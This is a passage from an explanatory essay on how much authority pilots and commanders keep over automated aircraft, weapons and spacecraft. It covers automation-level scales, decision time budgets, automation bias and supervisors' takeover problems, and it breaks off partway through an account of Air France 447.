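# Human-on-the-loop control of autonomous aircraft and spacecraft: how much authority a pilot or commander should keep

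## What does it mean to supervise an AI that flies?

In human-on-the-loop control, software flies an aircraft or spacecraft by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. The person may sit in the cockpit, in another aircraft or at a console on the ground. Engineers use the broader term "supervisory control" when a machine with its own sensors and computer runs unaided for limited periods while a person monitors it, occasionally steps in, or gives it new instructions. Designers and operators have to settle which decisions the person keeps.

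Pilots have handed over part of the flying for almost as long as aviation has existed. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a study by a US expert committee, traces the practice to the Sperry autopilot of 1912, which held an aircraft straight and level. At a Paris show in 1914, an aircraft fitted with it flew past steadily with both pilots standing on the wings. The council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described automation as a source of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

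Suppose a fighter jet's sensors detect an approaching missile. The jet's software can turn the aircraft hard, release decoys, jam the missile's seeker (the sensor in its nose that tracks the target) and propose a shot at whoever launched it. The pilot may have to approve an action first, be able to stop it, or only be told about it, and this can differ among the four actions.

A person is *in the loop* for an action if the machine needs that person's approval before taking it. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while he or she watches and can stop or redirect it, and *out of the loop* if the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. Suppose the jet's software waits for the pilot's approval before it fires, but announces the turn two seconds ahead and lets the pilot cancel. The pilot is then in the loop for the shot and on the loop for the turn. A pilot who learns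 of a decoy flare only as it is released is out of the loop for that release, because the flare can't be recalled, even if the pilot can prevent the next one. Jamming may also start without notice, but the pilot is on the loop for it because it lasts long enough for him or her to cut it short. The terms therefore describe a person's relation to one action at one moment. The same pilot may be on the loop for a turn when attentive, but out of the loop when too busy to react to a two-second warning.

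Official definitions have blurred whether a human can supervise an autonomous aircraft. In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, defined an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned one that "does not allow pilot intervention" in managing the flight. The National Research Council committee called this definition unfortunate because designers of both civil and military unmanned aircraft let operators intervene whenever they are in contact with the aircraft. The committee preferred "does not require", which allows for an operator on the loop, at least while the radio link works.

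### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale for dividing control between a person and a computer comes from work on undersea vehicles, where murky water and slow communications made direct remote control difficult. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table paraphrases the most familiar version, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), and applies each level to the jet's decoys.

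| Level | Who does what | Releasing decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The pilot sees the missile, picks a pattern and releases it |
| 2 | The computer lists every option | A display shows all the programmed patterns |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few | The display shows the patterns that suit this missile |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The display shows a single pattern |
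| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Decoys go when the pilot presses a button |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Decoys go after a countdown unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts and always informs the person | Decoys go and a message appears |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked | The pilot can look up the release in a log |
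| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its program selects the event for report | A message appears for some releases |
| 10 | The computer chooses and acts without regard to the person | Decoys go and the pilot has no part in it |

For command authority, the most important step is from level 5, where the system needs the pilot's consent, to level 6, where it acts unless the pilot vetoes the action before a countdown ends. The two can look almost identical on the display, with the same proposed action and a single button. But if the pilot is distracted, unconscious or undecided and doesn't respond, the system holds back at level 5 and acts at level 6. Which default is better depends on which mistake would do more harm. Wasting a few flares does far less harm than a missile hit, which favours the countdown. The case for waiting for consent is much stronger when the system proposes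 to fire on another aircraft, because a shot at the wrong one is irreversible.

Joe McDaniel, at a US Air Force medical research laboratory, made the same distinction for fighters in the late 1980s. His *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* calls a function "consent automation" if it shows a pending action and waits indefinitely for a "GO" input, and "optional consent" if it waits a fixed time and then proceeds. His rules require the cockpit to show the time remaining during any delay.

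McDaniel also found the older scale too narrow because it graded only decisions. From level 7 upwards, its levels differ in what the person is told, and none describes a person changing an action under way, so he added levels that do. Under "monitored automation", the operator can watch a function run, stop it and restart it, but cannot alter it. Under "adjustable automation", the operator can change a setting without interrupting the work. The jet's jammer needs one of these levels because level 7 alone would not show that the pilot can still switch it off.

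### One system at several levels

A single number for a whole system also leaves out a good deal, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided what a system does into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage. In the missile case, the settings might look like this.

| Stage | Decoys | Return shot |
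|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Warning sensors scan continuously without the pilot | The same sensors, plus radar that the pilot can point |
| Analysing | Software classes the missile and estimates the time to impact | Software estimates the launcher's position; the pilot judges whether it is hostile |
| Choosing | Software selects the pattern and timing | Software offers two options and the pilot picks one |
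| Acting | Software releases the decoys and informs the pilot (level 7) | The weapon leaves only after the pilot approves (level 5) |

The ALE-47, a widely used decoy dispenser, already works this way. Symetrics Industries' *ALE 47*, a supplier's description, describes three modes. In fully automatic mode, the system analyses the threat data, selects the type, number, pattern and timing of the decoys, and releases them without needing the crew's consent. In semi-automatic mode, the system does the same analysis and selection, but the aircrew must consent to the release. In manual mode, the crew decide whether they need decoys, choose a response programmed before the flight, and release it. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic therefore changes only one of the four stages, the acting stage.

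However, mode names are a poor guide to the level of automation. In the US Army's Chinook helicopter manual, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the entries for SEMI and AUTO on the same dispenser are identical: in both modes, the dispenser releases decoys without operator action once the missile detector registers a threat. A pilot who assumed that "semi-automatic" meant level 5 would be wrong in that helicopter. BAE Systems' product page, *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, recommends the automatic response because it "maximizes protection". That is plausible when seconds count, but the page is meant to sell the dispenser. It also leaves out the harm that false alarms can do.

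The four stages also show that a pilot's consent can add little protection. A pilot who approves the return shot relies on facts the machine produced in the earlier stages, and those facts may be wrong if, for example, the analysis has mistaken a friendly aircraft for the launcher. McDaniel's rule on weapons therefore requires at least *informed* consent, and another of his rules requires the system to mark any information whose accuracy is uncertain. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, similarly states that any automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. Without such information, the pilot's power to consent at the last stage is little more than a formality.

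### The authority a person can hold

The ten-level scale highlights the powers of consent and veto, but a commander has others, and can use some of them long before the missile is involved.

Setting the goal means deciding what the system should achieve, such as saving the aircraft above all else or pressing on to the target and accepting more risk. Setting limits means ruling out some ways of achieving it. A squadron might forbid flares below a certain height over a town, or any automatic turn that exceeds a given load on the airframe. Limits can also grant permission. Under pre-authorisation, a commander approves a class of actions in advance, on stated conditions, such as releasing decoys against any missile that the sensors class as heat-seeking. The National Research Council committee pointed out that even fully automatic devices such as car airbags depend on people to define the scope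 of their authority. Similarly, a pilot who is out of the loop when a flare is released may still have decided an hour earlier that the system could release it. The weakness of deciding in advance is that the pilot cannot yet see the situation to which the decision will apply.

An override changes an action already under way. For example, when a pilot pushes the stick against an automatic turn, the pilot's command replaces the computer's. McDaniel wanted pilots to be able to override critical functions with a single control action. The machine can also override the pilot, but McDaniel would let an automatic function take over from an incapacitated pilot only after it had queried the pilot and received no response.

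Disengagement goes further and takes the task away from the machine. It may be the ultimate safeguard in calm flight, but a pilot who switches off the defensive system with a missile seconds away must take over its work. McDaniel's rules ease the handover by requiring the function to hold a safe or neutral state after an interruption until the pilot makes a first control input. However, a neutral state may not be safe when a missile is approaching.

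McDaniel himself saw automation as delegated authority, conditional on continued good performance, that the pilot must be able to take back at will. He based this partly on the US rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led paper on electric air taxis, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe mismatches in which one agent has authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for the outcome. Delegation then gives the responsible agent the extra task of monitoring. Their example is an automatic hover mode, which could engage below a set speed, command the deceleration, or bring the aircraft all the way to a hover point. Some of these designs would affect the pilot's awareness and ability to intervene.

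### When the actions interact

So far, each of the jet's actions has had its own approval. That works if separate subsystems perform the actions and the actions do not affect one another, but in the missile case they do affect one another. A hard turn changes where the jammer's antennas can radiate and how the missile's seeker sees the decoys separate from the aircraft. It may also swing the nose away from the target of the return shot. Software that manages all the subsystems together can plan around these effects, which is a major reason to integrate them.

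If the pilot approves or rejects each of four actions separately, there are sixteen possible combinations, even before considering timing or order, and the software has worked out perhaps one or two of them. Suppose the pilot accepts the decoys and the jamming but vetoes the turn because of terrain ahead. The decoy pattern may have been right only for a turning aircraft. The pilot has approved every part of the resulting combination, but neither the pilot nor the software chose it as a whole.

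A designer could let the pilot approve or refuse the whole plan, with the software producing a new one after each refusal. This keeps the plan coherent, but a single button then covers actions that differ greatly in seriousness, and the pilot could easily miss a weapon release listed among the flares. Requiring separate approval for the shot and bundling the rest seems the better compromise. The pilot would still have little time to inspect the plan before judging it, and the dependence between the shot and the turn would remain.

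Outside combat, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can itself become a significant risk, since the pilot must predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene. Neogi and colleagues likewise want designers to consider how tasks depend on each other before automating any of them. Neither source discusses jammers and decoys, so applying these concerns to threat response is an inference, though a reasonable one. Learned behaviour makes prediction harder still. In the National Research Council committee's comparison, advanced autonomous systems usually respond differently to identical inputs and behave according to experience rather than design, while advanced automation only sometimes has the first trait and never has the second.

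### Flight controls, mission autonomy and tasks

Supervision also means different things at different levels of the system. Flight controls keep the aircraft stable and move its control surfaces to carry out commands such as a new heading. Mission autonomy is software that chooses the manoeuvres and tasks. For example, mission autonomy would choose to make a steep turn and in which direction, and the flight controls would hold the turn steady.

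The National Research Council study places both on one range, using a model from air combat in which any agent observes, orients itself, decides and acts, then starts again. A heading change may take one pass through that cycle. A digital flight control system may make thirty passes a second, too fast for anyone to consent or object to each one. People exercise their authority over such software earlier, when they design it, test it and set its limits. They also can't always turn it off in flight. Engineers designed the F-16 fighter of the 1970s to need a computer to stay in the air, so they gave the system four redundant channels.

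Pilots therefore gave up much of the flying, in this narrow sense, decades ago. In 1998, the first ground station for Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, had no stick or rudder pedals. Delays in satellite communication had already made it impossible to hand-fly such aircraft from a distance, so operators set points along a route instead. Mission autonomy takes over the choices those operators still made about where to go and what to do there.

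The FAA avoids drawing one line through the whole aircraft. Its framework starts from the idea that designers automate specific tasks, and it treats "autonomous aircraft" as too broad a term for setting requirements. Even navigation may need breaking down into smaller tasks first. For each task the framework then offers four categories:

- *Assistive* automation helps a pilot who performs the task.
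- *Supervised* automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over.
- *Alternative* automation needs no supervision while it operates, but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task in the rest.
- *Autonomous* automation performs the task without supervision and gives the pilot no means of performing it, so it has to cope with every possible operating condition.

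The FAA's four categories do not match the loop terms neatly, because the categories depend on whether the pilot must watch and whether the pilot could do the job, while the loop terms depend on whether the pilot can approve or stop a given action. Supervised automation is close to on the loop. Alternative automation has no counterpart, since a pilot may be free to look away and still be able to step in. None of the four categories depends on the pilot's consent. That may not matter much for certifying an air taxi, but for a weapon, consent is the power that McDaniel thought a pilot could never delegate.

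The agencies also differ over what the human is supervising. The FAA regards automation as a tool and discourages words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because, it says, they give pilots a false picture of what a system can do. Neogi and colleagues write of human–machine teams, and argue that a machine that appears to act independently, adapt and learn can lead people to cooperate with it as they would with another person. Both could be right, since people may well treat a machine as a colleague when it does not deserve that trust. BAE Systems already advertises a flare dispenser that "thinks for itself", and the FAA's caution about such language is the safer approach for a cockpit.

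## How much time is there for a human decision?

A pilot's power to approve or stop an action is useful only if there is time to use it. The time budget is the time between detecting a danger and the last moment at which action still works. Counting from the moment when the danger first comes within reach of the sensors:

*time budget = time to harm − time to sense and classify − time for the manoeuvre to take effect*

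A human decision fits only if:

*noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + radio delay < time budget*

A remote operator loses time to radio delay twice, first while the data arrives and again while the command travels back. A pilot in the cockpit has practically no radio delay.

The FAA's *AC 90-48D CHG 1*, a circular on avoiding mid-air collisions, similarly divides a pilot's response into stages, which total 12.5 seconds. The pilot takes 0.1 seconds to see an object, 1 second to recognise it as an aircraft and, as *Training Tip* from the US pilots' association AOPA also notes, 5 seconds to become aware of the collision course. The remaining 6.4 seconds go on choosing a turn, moving the controls and waiting for the aircraft to respond, though the formula above counts that last wait as part of the manoeuvre. Elsewhere the FAA describes a jet and a light twin-engined aircraft closing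 at about 750 mph. They close a two-mile gap in 10 seconds, and their pilots may not be able to see each other until they are closer than that.

### How long pilots take

Response times in experiments vary widely, largely because some failures are easier to notice than others. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, put eight test pilots and eight airline pilots through three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, used a simulator configured as a small propeller aircraft. They told their pilots that the study was about routine use of autopilots, then made the autopilot fail in several ways during the flight. Twenty-nine pilots took part in the first round and 24 in the second, some of whom had also been in the first.

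| Event | What alerted the pilot | Response time | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear after take-off | Light and voice warning | Mean about 4 s for both groups | Zheng and colleagues |
| Jammed stabiliser on approach | Warning on a display | Mean 5.5 s (test pilots), 4.9 s (airline pilots) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Blocked airspeed sensors | No announcement | Mean 23 s (test pilots), 43 s (airline pilots) | Zheng and colleagues |
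| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 12–15° a second | The roll itself | Median 3.1 s, slowest 43 s | Beringer and Harris |
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 6° a second | The roll itself | Median 8.5 s, slowest 107 s | Beringer and Harris |

Test pilots were no faster than airline pilots when given a clear warning, but their experience helped when they had to work out for themselves that the airspeed readings were wrong. Part of the increase from 4 seconds to 23 or 43 seconds comes from how the responses were timed. Timing stopped at full throttle in the wind shear scenario, but only once the pilot had levelled the aircraft in the airspeed scenario. The pilots knew that something would go wrong, so crews on an ordinary flight might well take longer.

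The autopilot failures show that pilots can respond faster when they have less time. A roll of 15° a second takes the aircraft past 60° of bank, the limit in the certification rules, in four seconds. Pilots noticed this violent roll quickly, and almost 80% had disconnected the autopilot within five seconds, but by then the aircraft would have passed the limit. They had more time in the slower roll but also responded more slowly. Certification practice allowed one second for detecting an obvious failure and three more before the pilot acted. In the slower roll, even the 18 pilots who simply disconnected the autopilot took an average of 5.9 seconds. Ten others first tried to override it by hand, and averaged 26 seconds. That was less dangerous than it sounds, because only one recovery in the whole first round went beyond 60° of bank.

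For safety, the slowest responses matter more than the average because one late recovery can destroy an aircraft. The same problem arises in research on drivers taking back control from automated cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton argued for reporting the full distribution of takeover times.

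Crews respond less reliably in real flights than the simulator's four-second responses suggest. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, detects an imminent conflict, it issues a "resolution advisory" that tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The crew only have to fly the manoeuvre the system has chosen, and international rules expect them to respond within five seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* examines 1,176 such advisories from a year of radar recordings over core European airspace. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What’s Going On Up There?*, report that crews followed only 38% of them. In 58% of cases, crews did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third incorrectly. Radar recordings don't include the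 crews' reasons. Some crews may have had the other aircraft in sight and decided the manoeuvre was unnecessary, rather than reacting slowly.

Pilots also respond more slowly when an event surprises them. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes a test in which Casner and colleagues found this with 18 pilots who faced a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure. Chen, Landman and colleagues had 26 pilots each fly eight scenarios in a motion simulator, and used a separate listening task to measure how fast they processed information. The more severe the startle, the slower they were on that task. A Flight Safety Foundation article cites research suggesting that thinking may stay impaired for up to 30 seconds after a strong startle, which is longer than many of the time budgets below.

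Designers have sometimes assumed that pilots would react faster than they did. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a simulator session in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when the 737 MAX's MCAS software wrongly moved the stabiliser. Ten seconds was also the threshold at which certain failures were classed as "catastrophic" for certification and required specific safeguards.

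These studies don't provide a single figure for pilot reaction time. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, judged a formal meta-analysis of the field impossible. Researchers at MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA, have timed crews' responses in 16,000 flight records. McCollum writes in *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* that cockpit design and training had until then relied on estimates and rules of thumb. For the comparisons that follow, a fair allowance is four to five seconds for a trained pilot with a clear warning and a rehearsed response, and tens of seconds for a pilot who must first work out what is wrong.

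### A dive towards the ground

Suppose a fighter is sinking at 150 metres per second. The recovery is a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift. One g holds the aircraft up, which leaves about 4 g, or 39 m/s², to stop the descent. The height lost is the square of the sink rate divided by twice the acceleration:

*150² ÷ (2 × 39) ≈ 290 metres*

The aircraft loses another 150 metres for each second the pilot hesitates. If the pilot starts to pull after one second, the total loss is about 440 metres. It is about 890 metres after four seconds, the average delay for the warned pilots in the wind shear, and about 1,560 metres after 8.5 seconds, the median for the slower autopilot roll.

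If the aircraft is 600 metres above the ground, it will hit in 4 seconds unless something changes. The pull-up takes 3.8 seconds, but the descent slows throughout, so the aircraft loses only as much height as it would in 1.9 seconds of unchecked descent. That leaves 2.1 seconds for a human decision, minus the time the sensors and software need. The real figure would be smaller still, because the example leaves out the time to roll upright and build up to 5 g.

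To give the pilot four seconds to think, the system would have to warn earlier, at 890 metres instead of 290. However, a pilot on a low-level mission may dive through that height on purpose, so many of the extra warnings would be false alarms. Pilots who get too many false alarms may stop responding to warnings.

The numbers in the example are close to those of a real emergency. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled it upright and put it into a 5 g climb. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the accident records for the US Air Force, found that most deaths in its fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because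 of combat or mechanical failure.

### From one second to several days

Two fighters flying at each other leave even less time. Edwards Air Force Base reports that in its tests of the AI-flown X-62A, the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph in nose-to-nose passes. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) describes 1,200 mph as the jets' own top speed, and two jets meeting head-on at that speed would have half as long. Even with 1.1 seconds, a jet that can accelerate sideways at 4 g needs about a second to move 20 metres out of the way, which leaves a tenth of a second for everything else.

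The time for a decision is longer, but easy to overestimate, when the target is a ballistic missile whose motor is still burning. Planners of the US missile-defence project Golden Dome want interceptors in orbit to strike during this "boost phase". The Cipher Brief's *Golden Dome Billion Dollar Gamble* says the phase lasts three to five minutes. Suppose the motor burns for three minutes, the satellites take 40 seconds to detect the launch and start tracking the missile, and the interceptor flies 500 kilometres at 5 kilometres per second, which takes 100 seconds. That leaves 40 seconds for a decision. A crew already at their consoles might confirm a recommendation in that time, but no one could find and brief a commander who was elsewhere.

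In this case, a government could give people more time to decide by deploying more interceptors. On the same assumptions, another 10 seconds of deliberation shortens an interceptor's reach from 500 to 450 kilometres and reduces the area it can cover by a fifth. The constellation would need roughly a quarter more interceptors to cover the same ground.

The table lists these cases with three others. The missile time is an example, since it depends on the missile's range and speed. The Mars delay follows from the distance between Earth and Mars and the speed of light.

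| Case | Time available | Where the figure comes from | Can a person decide after detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fighters, nose to nose | 1.1 s to collision | 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph, from Edwards Air Force Base | No |
| Fighter diving at the ground | Under 4 s to impact | The F-16 case in Airman Magazine | No |
| Missile approaching an aircraft | 5 to 30 s to impact | 3 km at 600 m/s; 30 km at 1,000 m/s | At the long end, if the choice is simple |
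| Ballistic missile with its motor burning | 3 to 5 min, including the interceptor's flight | The Cipher Brief | Only a prepared crew, and only just |
| Satellite conjunction | Usually days | Typical warning in low Earth orbit | Yes |
| Probe at Mars | Depends on the event; signals take about 3 to 22 min each way | 55 to 400 million km at the speed of light | Only if the event is slower than the round trip |

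The time available for a human decision depends on warning and signal delay as well as speed. Two satellites can meet at more than 10 kilometres per second, nearly twenty times as fast as the fighters, but their orbits are predictable, so controllers can see the meeting coming and have time to discuss it. At Mars, signal delay can prevent controllers from responding in time even to slow events. A landing takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere, so for most positions of the two planets the craft has landed or crashed before controllers on Earth could answer its first signal. Better displays and training can help controllers decide faster, but they can't reduce the signal delay.

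### The argument from speed

When time is shortest, the case for letting the machine act by itself is very strong. Pilots in the wind-shear test had a clear warning and a rehearsed response, and they still took twice as long as the dive from 600 metres allows. Requiring the pilot's consent in that dive would in practice prevent the recovery. A veto would add little, because the countdown would end before the pilot could respond. An unconscious pilot can neither consent nor veto. The machine should have authority here if it is right often enough that acting is safer than waiting, even if its judgement is no better than the pilot's.

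The argument for letting software act without human consent is stronger in combat, because an opponent gains by shortening the time available for a decision. If only one side waits four seconds for consent, it loses four seconds in every exchange. Several threats at once make this worse, since the software can handle them in parallel but the pilot has to take them more or less in turn.

The argument from speed supports less than its proponents sometimes claim. OODA Loop, summarising an opinion piece on Golden Dome, treats a window of about three minutes as a reason to build AI into the decision. A person can decide many things in three minutes. But tracking the missile and flying the interceptor take up part of that window, and the time left, which depends partly on how many interceptors the government buys, may be too short for a person. Speed is also a reason for automation of any kind,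 which need not involve learned software. Auto GCAS, for example, compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Having only five seconds to release decoys also doesn't justify an automatic return shot, because the return shot has a later deadline.

### Deciding beforehand

When there is too little time for a person to decide during the flight, they can authorise a response in advance, so that the machine only has to check whether the agreed conditions hold. The person then has hours to make the decision. This works if they can know beforehand everything that matters to the choice, or can trust the machine to measure the rest.

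The dive meets that test almost perfectly. The jet has a terrain database and measures its own position and speed, and nothing the pilot might learn in the last two seconds would be a good reason to hit the ground. Collision avoidance between fighters is similar, provided each jet has the other's position. Decoys meet the test a little less well because the sensors may mistake something harmless for a missile, but the consequences of such a mistake are minor.

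A Mars landing also suits pre-authorisation. Engineers can't know the wind on the day or exactly where the craft will land, but they agree on the goal and can equip the craft to measure its height and speed. Pre-authorisation works less well for surprises. If a dust devil crosses the camera's view and the software has no instruction to photograph it, the controllers will learn of it too late to get a picture.

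A return shot fails the test more seriously. A squadron commander can decide before take-off that pilots may fire on aircraft that attack them. The commander cannot know then whether the aircraft at the estimated launch point will be the one that fired, or whether a friendly jet will have crossed in front of it. Software that fires under the earlier permission has to establish those facts itself during the attack, so the commander has in effect approved its error rate.

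Boost-phase interception has the same difficulty, with far more at stake. Satellites can detect a rocket by the heat of its motor, but they can't tell what it carries. Early in the burn, its path may fit several destinations, including orbit, so a missile can look like a space launch. Waiting for the path to become clear uses up the time available for a decision. A government could narrow the permission, for example to launches from a given area after other evidence has confirmed that an attack is under way. That would preserve the human decision for later missiles in the attack, but not for the first, when the evidence is thinnest and a mistake could start a war.

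Pre-authorised actions can sometimes give people more time for the decisions that remain. If the jet turns and releases decoys by itself and the missile misses, the pilot may have a minute to find out who fired it. A boost-phase defence has no comparable way to gain time. Once the motor burns out, the missile can release its warhead and decoys, and a government that waited must rely on whatever defences it has further along the missile's path.

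## Can someone who only watches take over in time?

The allowance of four to five seconds assumes a clear warning and a rehearsed response. A supervisor may have neither, because the software may fly correctly for hours and then fail without warning or in a way that no one has practised for. The supervisor has to notice the problem, work out what is happening and then fly the aircraft, and can fail at any of these steps.

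### Noticing that something is wrong

In Norman Mackworth's vigilance tests of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for up to two hours and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps as time went on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults. But a person still has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months probably won't be checking. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

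The half-hour limit applies to passive watching. Neogi and colleagues point out that the Fitts report, an early and much-cited study of what people and machines each do best, called people poor monitors only when they watch passively. Bainbridge similarly observed that plant operators notice odd readings on the instruments they use to control the process but may miss them on others. Part of the problem therefore comes from the job, which a designer can change.

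People also watch less carefully when a machine is monitoring for them. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied this tendency through the 1990s with Mark Burdick and others, called it automation bias. It produces *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't signal it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

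Skitka described the basic experiment in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always accurate.

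Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

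The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses to about 89. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. The aid was worth having if every error does equal harm, but not if an error on those 12 events does twice as much harm as an ordinary miss. In an aircraft, a failure that both the machine and the pilot miss could easily be that much worse.

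Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have screens in place of most dials. Some of the pilots later "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that were never there. This is a problem for any system that relies on consent, because a pilot can sincerely but wrongly report having checked a target before approving the shot.

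### Working out what is happening

A supervisor who notices a failure may still not know what state the aircraft is in. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then had the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and found that people lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task.

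Bainbridge had explained that this knowledge is slow to recover because it consists mostly of an operator's conclusions about what the process has been doing and will do next, and those take time to build up. Operators at manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot in an emergency has no time to do this and has to act on what the displays show at that moment.

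A more recent simulator study suggests that looking at the display is not enough. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues recruited 28 people to play an intelligence analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft flown by an automated pilot. Participants classified ships, and the aircraft took damage if it came within range of an enemy ship's weapons. In one mode, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern and the participant had to redirect it around enemy ships. In the other, it avoided them by itself.

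Automatic avoidance greatly reduced the damage when there were many ships. However, only 44.4% of participants passed a question about the situation when avoidance was automatic, compared with 70.3% when they did the avoiding themselves. Eye trackers showed that they looked at the console as much in both modes. The drop in awareness may be smaller than it seems, because the questions differed. One asked for the number of red targets and the other for the emptiest quarter of the search area, which may be harder to remember.

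The failures in this study are better evidence. When many ships were present, the software occasionally could not find a safe path. It then flew the aircraft into weapons range without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant rerouted it by hand. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute the damage to over-reliance. That seems partly right, but another cause was that the software failed silently after users had come to trust it.

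### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it is about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates whatever he or she can specify and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including handling the abnormal conditions for which no one could write a program.

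Operators used to prepare for those abnormal conditions by doing the ordinary work. Manual skill depends on fine judgements of how far to move a control and when, and people lose these without practice. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few movements and the process settles smoothly at its new level, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may overcorrect in the same way, and then have trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

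Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but they have less practice and more to do. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

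Her most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people, then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, the person can't verify its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A pilot with a veto over an AI's manoeuvre faces this problem even in good conditions. The manoeuvre may look wrong because the software has made a mistake or because it has found a better one than the pilot would have chosen.

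### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published its final report in July 2012. The aircraft had been cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls after the captain left for his rest period.

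At 2:10:05, the airspeed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The automatic thrust also disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The co-pilot flying the aircraft said he had the controls. He moved the sidestick rapidly left and right, almost from stop to stop, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed.

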